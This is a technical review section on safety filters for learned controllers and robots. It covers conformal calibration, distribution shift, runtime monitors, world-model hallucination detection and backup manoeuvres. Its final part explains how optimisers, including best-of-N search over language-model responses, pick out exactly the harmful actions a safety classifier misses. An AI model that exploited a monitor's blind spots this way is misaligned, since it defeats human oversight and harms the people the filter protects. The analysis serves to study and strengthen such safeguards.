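Many filters contain a number that can't be derived from theory, such as the score at which a learned classifier refuses an action, or the margin that a barrier-function filter adds for prediction errors. Designers can find such a number by experiment, as AL-Sunni and colleagues did for their drone. Conformal calibration is a more systematic method that sets the number from recorded cases and limits the error rate without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. But the limit holds only if new cases resemble the recorded ones, which they often don't once the filter is in use.

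### From recorded unsafe actions to a threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action that scores τ or more. The designers want the filter to miss at most a fraction δ of unsafe actions. They collect n unsafe actions that were not used to train the classifier and sort their scores from lowest to highest. They then set τ to the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

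*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* used this method for its maze filters, with 598 calibration actions and a δ of 2 percent. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, τ was the 11th lowest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the calibration actions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the action only if its score takes one of the 11 lowest places, which has probability 11/599, or 1.8 percent. This limit holds however bad the classifier is, though a poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

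A stricter limit requires more data and causes more false alarms. A δ of 2 percent requires at least 49 calibration actions, and a δ of 0.2 percent requires at least 499, because k would be zero with fewer. In the maze, when δ was tightened from 2 to 0.2 percent, the filter with its own safety code refused 28 percent of safe actions instead of 16 percent, and the filter using the planner's code refused 67 percent instead of 30 percent.

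Designers can limit false alarms instead of misses. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for a two-armed robot on recordings of normal operation. This limits how often the detector flags a normal run, but not how many failures it misses.

### What the limit averages over

The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

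Even then, the 2 percent limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. They have only one, and if it happens to contain few low scores, τ will be too high. With 598 independent actions and k = 11, the filter's true miss rate is above 2 percent for about 35 percent of possible calibration sets, and above 2.8 percent for about 5 percent of them. Designers who want the limit to hold for 95 percent of calibration sets can use the 7th lowest score instead of the 11th.

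The limit also applies only to the average across kinds of hazard. Suppose a delivery robot's calibration set contains 1,000 unsafe actions, of which 900 would hit a wall and 100 a glass door. For a δ of 2 percent, τ is the 20th lowest score, so 19 actions score below it. If 4 of these involve walls and 15 involve glass doors, the filter misses about 1.9 percent of unsafe actions overall, but 0.4 percent of wall collisions and 15 percent of glass door collisions. The maze filter on the planner's code had a similar gap between block hazards and the rest.

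Designers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of hazard if they know which kinds matter. For glass doors alone, τ would be the second lowest of the 100 scores. But this works only if the filter can tell a glass door from an open doorway.

### How a filter in use breaks exchangeability

The simplest cause is a move to a new place. If the delivery robot moves to a building where half of the unsafe actions involve glass doors, the miss rate rises to about 7.7 percent, although neither the robot nor the filter has changed. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists other causes, including different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

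Another cause is that successive time steps depend on each other. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* calibrated a cruise-control filter's margin on 500 single steps of simulated driving to cover 90 percent of the model's prediction errors. The margin covered 97 percent of new single steps. The researchers then simulated 120 episodes of 500 steps each, in which the car followed a vehicle that braked and accelerated. In every episode, at least one error exceeded the margin, and in 21 percent of episodes the car came closer than the required following distance.

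The errors beyond the margin came in clusters. About 97 percent of them occurred while the vehicle in front was changing speed, which the model assumed it would not do. Hard braking produced errors of about 0.4 on the study's combined scale of speed and distance, compared with a margin of 0.09. The calibration steps came from ordinary cruising, so doubling their number raised the share of safe episodes only from 79 to 80 percent. Halving the permitted error rate instead had the same effect.

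Designers can avoid the problem of dependent steps by treating each episode as one case and calibrating on its largest error. In a separate test of 180 episodes, this increased the number of safe episodes from 149 to 170, while use of the fallback rose only from 1.36 to 1.41 percent of steps. But 500 steps of driving then count as one calibration case. The larger margin also changes how the car drives, so the old episodes are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

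Any filter that intervenes can have this effect on its own data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates a filter that switches between a planner and a fallback, and notes that the filter can switch differently in use than it did during data collection. People near the system may also react to its behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. If the car's designers use data from these crossings to justify driving faster, the pedestrians may no longer cross in the same way.

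### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the designers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method. Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case x is in the new conditions than in the calibration data. Calibration case i then receives the weight

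pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new case, whose own weight is w(x) divided by the same sum. For the filter, τ becomes the highest calibration score for which the weight of the new case plus the weights of all calibration cases below τ is at most δ.

In the new building, glass doors account for 50 percent of the unsafe actions instead of 10, so each glass-door action has w = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each wall action has w = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To bring the miss rate back to 2 percent, τ has to fall until only about three glass-door actions score below it instead of 15.

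Reweighting makes the result less reliable by making it depend more on fewer cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a reduction in the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the estimate is about 360, so the 1,000 weighted calibration actions are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

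The method has strong assumptions. The designers must know w, or estimate it from data and accept the errors in the estimate. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) states. That relationship changes for the car on the slippery road, where combinations of speed and distance that used to be safe become unsafe. The calibration set of unsafe actions contains no such combinations, so the method cannot give them more weight.

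### Calibrating for every shift up to a certain size

Designers who don't know how conditions will change can instead protect against every change up to a certain size. They choose a distance ε and consider all distributions within ε of the calibration distribution. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With this measure, the miss rate is at most δ + ε. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* uses the same reasoning for its prediction errors.

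To keep the total at 2 percent, the designers have to calibrate at 2 percent minus ε. In the maze, a radius of 1 percent would raise the share of safe actions refused from 16 to about 20 percent, even for the filter with its own safety code. A radius of 2 percent would allow no misses in calibration, so the filter would have to refuse every action.

Real shifts can be much larger than this. The delivery robot's move to the new building is a shift of 40 percent, for which the bound allows a miss rate of 42 percent, but the actual rate was 7.7 percent. The bound is so much higher because the ball also contains the worst possible change, in which the filter misses every added case.

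As with a disturbance bound, someone has to choose the radius, and data from the old conditions cannot show how large it needs to be. The cruise-control study assumed a value of ε for its theorem rather than estimating it.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address the shift that occurs when other agents react to a change in the robot's plan. The robot stays outside a tube around each agent's predicted path. After each round of driving, the designers find the tube radius q that would have covered the required share of the recorded paths. If the robot's next plan differs from the last by at most d, and other agents' paths change by at most β per unit of change in the plan, a tube of radius q + βd is wide enough for the next round.

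The new plan also depends on the new radius. The researchers solve this circular problem with a constant κ, which limits how much the other agents' paths can change per unit of change in the radius. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation of one drone among five others, the first radius was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After a few more rounds the radius settled near 1 m.

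They also simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the prediction ignored this reaction. The tube was supposed to contain at least 90 percent of the pedestrian's paths. When the researchers calibrated only once, it soon contained almost none. When they recalibrated after every round without the extra margin, the tube also missed the target in the early rounds, though coverage later recovered. With the extra margin, the tube met the target throughout, but its radius was 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the single calibration, so the car had to take a less efficient path.

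In the drone simulation, every method avoided collisions in all the tests. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to the changes in the robot's plan.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to barrier-function filters and limits the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run. Both methods require a limit on how strongly the surroundings react. Designers can derive this limit for simulated drones but can only estimate it for real pedestrians.

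### Adjusting the margin during use

Adaptive conformal inference does not need a model of the shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced it for predictions whose accuracy becomes known one step later. The margin at step t is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. After each step, the method updates αₜ by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. Each such error lowers αₜ and so widens the margin. If αₜ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no further error can occur until αₜ has recovered. For this reason the long-run error rate approaches α for any sequence of data.

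The guarantee is weak over short periods. With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.2, the error rate over the first T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T, so it can be as high as 37 percent over 100 steps and just under 22 percent over 1,000. The filter also becomes less cautious during periods without errors. αₜ rises by 0.01 after each step without an error, so after 80 such steps the margin can shrink to zero just before a hazard appears. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version with bounds over shorter periods.

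In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) applied the method to filters that use a learned estimate of how safe each action is. Their filter records an error when the estimate is more optimistic than a new estimate made one step later. They call the guarantee "soft" because it limits only the long-run rate of these errors. The filter never observes how safe an action actually is, so if the encoder discards an obstacle, both estimates can be wrong at once.

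They tested the filter on a simulated car that uses camera images to drive to a series of goals among obstacles. With the filter running, the car reached states that were rare in the training data, where the filter's estimates were less accurate. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The count of unsafe steps relies on the learned estimate.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
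|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 50% target | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter allowed far fewer unsafe steps than the filter with a fixed threshold, and it used the fallback about as much. But both kinds of filter prevented the car from reaching most of its goals.

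The method helped less in the cruise-control study. In one test, the adaptive margin covered 84 percent of errors, short of the 90 percent target. The researchers then stopped the margin from falling below its original value, which raised coverage to 91 percent. The number of safe episodes stayed at 157 out of 180, because the extra coverage came at moments that did not affect whether an episode was safe.

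In the study's largest comparison, with 2,400 episodes, a fixed conformal margin and adaptive conformal inference each kept 89 percent of episodes safe. A worst-case filter that required an action to be safe under eight different vehicle models kept 99 percent safe. It changed the planner's action in 8.0 percent of steps, compared with about 6.5 percent for the other two. However, the eight models included every combination of mass, slope and actuator strength in the test, an advantage the worst-case filter might not have on a real road.

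### Certifying a margin with e-values

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a large margin known to be safe and reduces it only when there is enough evidence that a smaller margin is adequate. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that a smaller margin c is inadequate, meaning that the model's error exceeds c with a probability of at least α at every step.

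Suppose α is 10 percent. The e-value starts at 1. After each step, the filter multiplies it by 1.05 if the error stayed within c and by 0.55 if it did not. If the error exceeds c exactly 10 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The e-value then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the error exceeds c more often, the chance is no greater. The filter therefore certifies c when the e-value reaches 20, and the probability that it certifies c wrongly is at most 5 percent. Certification takes 62 steps if no error exceeds c, and each error above c cancels the growth from about 12 steps within c.

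The filter can check the e-value after every step without weakening the guarantee, which is why the method is called anytime-valid. The method needs neither exchangeability nor a calibration set. The argument uses only the probability of an error at each step given everything that has happened so far, so it still holds when the filter's own actions influence the data.

A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some point during the test. The filter can use the smaller margin only if α plus a bound on how much the risk could have risen since then does not exceed a second limit, α₀. This bound depends on how far the state and the command have changed and on how much the distribution of disturbances can change. The designers have to know or estimate that last quantity, so they are again choosing a disturbance bound. They also have to know a starting margin that is always large enough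 and always leaves the filter an action to permit.

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a maze with disturbances that varied over time. They set α₀ to 30 percent and ran each method 200 times. The table shows two versions of their filter, which differ in how tightly they bound the rise in risk.

| Method | Average margin, as a share of the starting margin | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
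|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| E-values, tight bound | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| E-values, loose bound | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Starting margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adaptive conformal inference limits only the average over time, so exceeding 30 percent at some steps does not violate its guarantee. The e-value filter with the tight bound reduced the average mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. With the loose bound, it saved almost no time because it could rarely use a smaller margin.

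A risk of up to 30 percent per step is very high for a safety guarantee. An error beyond the margin doesn't always take the robot out of the safe set, but the paper's bound for a whole run has to allow for the possibility that it does. With a 20 percent chance of a false certificate, as in these tests, the bound reaches 100 percent within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. A much lower limit on the risk per step requires far more data. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over 1,000 steps with a smaller margin, the filter would first need about a million steps without a single error beyond that margin, which is more than a day of continuous driving at ten steps per second.

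## Detecting during operation that the model no longer holds

The methods in the previous section adjust a filter's margin but leave its model unchanged. A filter can also check whether the model still applies and switch to its fallback if it doesn't. The water-tank shield had no such check, and it permitted every action once the water level no longer matched its model.

Some checks compare what has just happened with what the model permits. Others measure how uncertain a learned model is about what will happen next.

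### Comparing observations with a verified model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and derives formulas from it. A computer can check these formulas during operation to establish whether the real system still behaves like the model.

The example is also a water tank. A controller measures the level x at least every ε seconds and chooses a flow f of at most 1 litre per second, in or out. To keep the level from exceeding the maximum m, the flow must satisfy f ≤ (m − x)/ε. After t seconds, the level should be x + ft.

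ModelPlex derives three monitors from such a model. The controller monitor checks the chosen flow against these limits before the valve moves. The prediction monitor, also in advance, checks whether the flow would still be safe if the real tank deviated from the model by up to a fixed bound. The model monitor compares successive measurements to check whether the level has changed as predicted.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and a faulty valve lets in 0.2 litres per second more than the controller commands. At 99 litres, the controller monitor permits a flow of 0.5 litres per second. Over the next 2 seconds, 1.4 litres flow in, which is 0.4 more than the tank can hold, so the model monitor detects the fault only as the tank overflows. At 50 litres, the same command raises the level to 51.4 litres instead of 51, and the monitor detects the fault while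 the tank still has room for 48.6 litres. A prediction monitor that allowed for an error of 0.2 litres per second would have limited the commanded flow at 99 litres to 0.3 litres per second and prevented the overflow.

ModelPlex can therefore stop a bad command before it is carried out, but it can detect a wrong model only once the system's behavior deviates from that model. This is early enough if the system is far from the edge of the safe set or if the deviation stays within the prediction monitor's bound. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only for deviations within the bound. For larger ones, ModelPlex still switches to the fallback, but this may not keep the system safe.

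In a later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), they point out that a physical system cannot go back in time after an error, whereas a program can often stop and try something else. Their recovery theorem for a wrong model assumes that the fallback starts from the last state before the mismatch. In practice, the fallback starts at least one measurement later. A car moving at 20 m/s and checked ten times per second travels at least 2 m in that time.

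The same paper deals with inaccurate sensors. Suppose a model assumes that another vehicle keeps a constant speed, which a sensor measures to within 1 m/s. Readings of 20, 21.5 and 23 m/s pass a check that compares each reading with the one before, because two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 2 m/s. But the first reading implies a speed of at most 21 m/s and the third a speed of at least 22 m/s, so the speed must have changed. A monitor that tracks which speeds are consistent with all the readings so far detects this. The proofs assume that the sensors stay within their stated accuracy, but the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa flight did not.

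In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this approach to verified executable programs and tested the controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical model is faithful, and the monitors check this during operation.

### How learned world models hallucinate

ModelPlex needs equations that someone has written down and verified. A world model learned from video has no such equations, and it can predict a plausible future even when it has no basis for the prediction. Hansen and Wang (2026) call such predictions hallucinations in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. To study them, they trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks.

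Some hallucinations arise in the encoder, before the model predicts anything. In an unfamiliar maze, the encoder may place the agent and the goal correctly but surround them with walls from a maze in its training data. In other cases, the prediction hardly depends on the action, so a filter that used it could not distinguish braking from accelerating. Longer predictions can also contain impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after leaving the field.

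These errors were concentrated where training data was sparse. Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs that can be computed without labels. The first is how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the steps of its computation, and the third is how much it varies with the random noise it starts from. On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each sign had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error.

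The first sign also responded to new tasks. It averaged 3.9 on ten tasks absent from training and fell to 1.1 after the model learned from 50 recordings per task. The researchers collected these recordings by steering towards situations where the sign was high. All the tasks were simulated, so it is unclear how well the signs would work with noisy sensors on a real robot.

### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

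Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a safety filter can fail when its world model hallucinates. A simulated car had to avoid a circular region and a rectangular one, but the training data contained no drives into the rectangle. When the world model had to predict such a drive, it falsely predicted that the car would jump out of the rectangle to a safe place. A filter trained on these predictions can treat the rectangle as harmless, or even as an escape from the circle.

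Their filter, UNISafe, uses an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict the next code from the current code and action. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree where they had little. Each network predicts a probability distribution, and the filter measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution),

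where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If an outcome is random but familiar, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and u is zero.

The designers then use conformal calibration on familiar recordings to set a threshold for u. As with the failure detector for the two-armed robot, this limits false alarms but not misses, because the designers have no recordings of unfamiliar situations.

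The filter counts every predicted step with u above the threshold as a failure, just like a collision. It uses the world model's predictions to learn how close each state comes to failure under the best available actions, and to learn a fallback policy that takes those actions. The fallback therefore steers towards states that are safe and familiar. The filter no longer treats a jump out of the rectangle as an escape, because it has already counted a failure by the time the car lands somewhere safe in the prediction.

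In a test where the training data contained only safe drives, UNISafe recognised 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56 percent of unsafe states, because hallucinated states often look familiar. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 percent.

Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

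| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Learned filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented about half of the failures, but it overrode the planner far more often than the filter that ignored uncertainty did. The version that also reacted to ordinary randomness had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

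Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded attempts at the block game Jenga in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. The researchers do not guarantee the safety of the whole system. They assume it starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions.

### When every network makes the same mistake

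UNISafe's networks can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery region, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had all learned from the same ordinary drives, so they agreed on the wrong speed, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed to prevent a crash, because both of the safety estimates it compares came from the same inaccurate world model.

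Disagreement can also fade as a prediction gets longer. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, started predictions from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. The networks disagreed at first, but their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards situations common in the training data. UNISafe can still use an early warning, because a single step with disagreement above the threshold counts as a failure, whatever follows. But if the early steps stay just below the threshold, the later ones may not exceed it either.

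An ensemble therefore helps when the unfamiliar condition shows up in its inputs. More networks trained on the same data would not have helped on the slippery ground, but a speed sensor that does not share the camera's faults could have shown that the car was moving too fast. But sensors measure only present conditions, so one that measures grip under the wheels cannot warn of ice around the next bend.

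Cao and Bansal's filter compares predictions with observations, as ModelPlex does. After each action, it measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the code the model predicted and the code the encoder computes from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches the codes within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery ground, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

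The researchers also tested the filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying recorded throws in 480 runs. When the camera images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the others. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, which it detected as unfamiliar. In a simulated task with delayed images or a changed time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it kept classifying the robot's situation as unfamiliar, so the robot often stalled.

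Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but they don't formally guarantee safety. With the settings for the real robot, the error could still exceed the radius in up to 45 percent of steps, even over a very long run, and this limit holds with only 75 percent confidence. The filter also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, so the system has to survive the first such error. It can measure errors only in the information the encoder keeps, so it could not have detected that the cart with the balanced pole was about to leave the track.

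### Fallbacks that depend on the same model

Detecting a wrong model helps only if the fallback still works, and designers usually validate the fallback in that same model. In the slippery road example, braking is both the fallback and the first action that reveals the lack of grip. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is travelling at 19.6 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2 m/s, so a monitor could detect the error almost immediately. But the car is then 28 m from the wall and needs 48 m to stop.

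A learned fallback can fail in the same way. The car that Seo and colleagues simulated drives at 1 m/s and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so it needs 0.8 m to turn away from a wall straight ahead. At 1.5 times that speed, it would need 1.2 m. A fallback that starts to turn one metre from the wall would work in the model but hit the wall on slippery ground.

Cao and Bansal's filter also uses a fallback learned in the faulty world model. It succeeded on the slippery ground because it started the fallback earlier. Starting earlier can compensate for a fallback that is weaker than predicted, but not for one that acts in the wrong direction, as when the race-car filter steered into the wall at 6 m/s.

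### Backup manoeuvres and simple controllers

Some filters start from a known backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, instead of a learned fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such designs. In each, the backup manoeuvre must avoid all failure states and end in a set of states where it can keep the system safe from then on.

The designs differ in how they use the manoeuvre. Model Predictive Shielding applies the usual fallback test, permitting an action only if the backup could safely take over one step later. A design called gatekeeper looks for the longest time the planner could act before the backup takes over. Suppose a car steering around an obstacle would hit it by braking now, but could brake safely once past it. Model Predictive Shielding would not let the planner continue, while gatekeeper could. A backup barrier function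 changes the planner's command only as much as needed to keep the manoeuvre available.

All three designs predict the manoeuvre with the same equations of motion, so an error in those equations affects both the check and the backup. Because gatekeeper permits more, it may also have to rely on a longer prediction, which gives errors more time to grow.

The Simplex architecture switches from a complex controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a Simplex monitor checks the controller's commands, while ModelPlex also checks whether the system complies with the rest of the model. A simple fallback is easier to verify and can depend on fewer assumptions. For example, braking in a straight line requires a minimum deceleration and a clear path, whereas swerving also depends on sideways grip and what is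 in the next lane.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a good fallback if the system has room to stop under the worst plausible conditions and can then safely stay where it is. A slow robot in an empty corridor usually meets both requirements. The car on the slippery road does not have enough room, and a car that stops on a railway crossing cannot safely stay there. The simulated vehicle that overheated in a hot region had learned to stop there because its camera could not show the damage until it left the region.

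An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

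This fallback relies on a model of how quickly the aircraft can pull out of a dive and on an estimate of where the ground is. If either is wrong, the system may pull up too late. After a successful recovery, the aircraft is still flying, so the pilot must regain consciousness or another controller must take over before the fuel runs out.

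## Optimisers that seek out the filter's errors

A veto filter's guarantee applies whatever the planner is trying to achieve, as long as its premises hold, but the planner's goal can matter a great deal when a premise fails. A filter that misses one unsafe action in fifty may be good enough for a planner that rarely proposes unsafe actions, but not for one that searches thousands of actions for the highest payoff.

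### When a planner can ignore safety

Hsu and colleagues describe a "perfect" filter, which uses the largest possible safe set. It leaves an action unchanged if it would keep the system in that set under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise replaces it. They show that the best planner for the filtered system, designed with no regard for safety, performs as well as the best planner designed with safety as a constraint, because the filter removes only actions that no safe planner could have used. Separate teams can therefore build the filter and the planner, the first without knowing the task and the second without knowing the hazards.

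*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to policies that learn by trial and error. A policy that trains behind a perfect filter never leaves the safe set, and if the learning algorithm converges, the filtered policy is as good as the best safe one. *FAITH* (2026), a recent design for robots with many joints and sensors, relies on the same separation of safety from performance and puts no safety term in the planner's reward.

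But most robots have to use an imperfect filter. A filter that is too strict only reduces the planner's performance somewhat. If the filter is too permissive, separating it from the planner becomes a weakness, because the planner's own objective doesn't discourage the harmful actions that the filter allows.

### Why the best permitted action is often at the edge

A safety limit changes a planner's behaviour only if the planner would otherwise exceed it, and the best permitted action then usually lies on the limit. In the slippery-road example, a planner that maximises progress keeps driving until the wall is 30 m away, the last point the filter permits, and crashes. A planner that braked 60 m from the wall would have stopped in time, even with the same faulty filter.

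*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies optimisers that must respect a learned constraint, such as a model of the pressure in a water network. In simulations of two chemical processes, 64 and 70 percent of the optimiser's decisions lay within a millionth of the constraint's edge.

They also give a simple example of how this defeats a safety margin. A decision consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, u and v, and is safe if u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint ignores u and accepts any decision with v ≤ 1 − q, where q is the margin. A margin of 0.9 is large enough for 90 percent of random decisions. But if the task rewards large values of both numbers, the optimiser chooses u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is unsafe. If the task rewards a large v and a small u, it chooses u = 0 and v = 0.1, which is safe. The share of unsafe decisions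 can therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the mix of tasks. Raising the margin to 0.99 reduces the amount by which unsafe decisions exceed the limit from 0.1 to 0.01, but doesn't make them less frequent.

A planner designed without accounting for the filter can also get stuck at the boundary of the safe set. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), some runs of a filtered controller stopped there instead of reaching their target. The system may also chatter, with the planner repeatedly directing it across the boundary and the filter pushing it back.

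### Ten misses among 10,000 actions

Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate actions are unsafe and the filter misses 2 percent of those, so it accepts 10 unsafe actions. If it raises no false alarms, it also accepts all 9,500 safe ones, and an accepted action chosen at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose every unsafe action has a higher payoff than any safe one, perhaps because cutting corners saves time. A planner that evaluates all 10,000 candidates and takes the highest-payoff action the filter accepts will always pick one of the 10 unsafe actions, even though the filter's miss rate is still 2 percent.

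The risk grows with the amount of search. If the planner draws N candidates at random from a large supply with the same proportions, each has a 0.1 percent chance of being an unsafe action that the filter misses. The chance that at least one of them is, and so wins, is

1 − 0.999^N.

The risk that the filter misses at least one unsafe action is 1 percent with 10 candidates, 9.5 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. To keep the risk at 0.1 percent with 10,000 candidates, the filter could miss only about 2 in every million unsafe actions.

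### The optimiser's curse and the top of the payoff scale

An optimiser's tendency to seek out a filter's errors resembles the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is usually too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Among 100 equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

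Requiring an option to pass a test has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for a harmful change that passes only if a measurement error makes it look beneficial. The same calculation could apply to a safety filter whose position estimates have a standard error of 1 m. If an action ends 1 m outside the safe set, the filter accepts it 16 percent of the time, and in those cases the estimation error averages 1.53 m. Errors are therefore larger among accepted unsafe actions than among actions in general.

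But a planner behind a filter selects actions by payoff, not by estimated safety, so its search raises the chance of a miss only if payoff and harm are related. If they are unrelated, the accepted action with the highest payoff in the example is unsafe 0.1 percent of the time, however many candidates the planner considers. If unsafe actions always have lower payoffs than safe ones, more search makes the choice safer.

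The average correlation can be misleading, because only the highest payoffs matter when there are many candidates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance of an unsafe choice approaches 100 percent if many missed unsafe candidates but almost no safe ones exceed some payoff level. In their toy example, about one in 40 accepted candidates was unsafe. The unsafe ones had a lower average estimated payoff (0.2 compared with 0.8), but their payoffs varied five times as much. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3 percent with one candidate to 99.96 percent with 8,192.

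### Experiments with stronger search

Wachi and colleagues also tested a language model on 714 prompts, most of which asked for harmful material. A safety classifier filtered the model's responses, and a reward model picked the best of those that passed. A second classifier judged whether the chosen response was harmful. As the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share judged harmful rose from 9.1 to 13.4 percent. With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, the share fell to 6.8 percent. The second reward model gave lower rankings to the harmful responses that had passed the filter.

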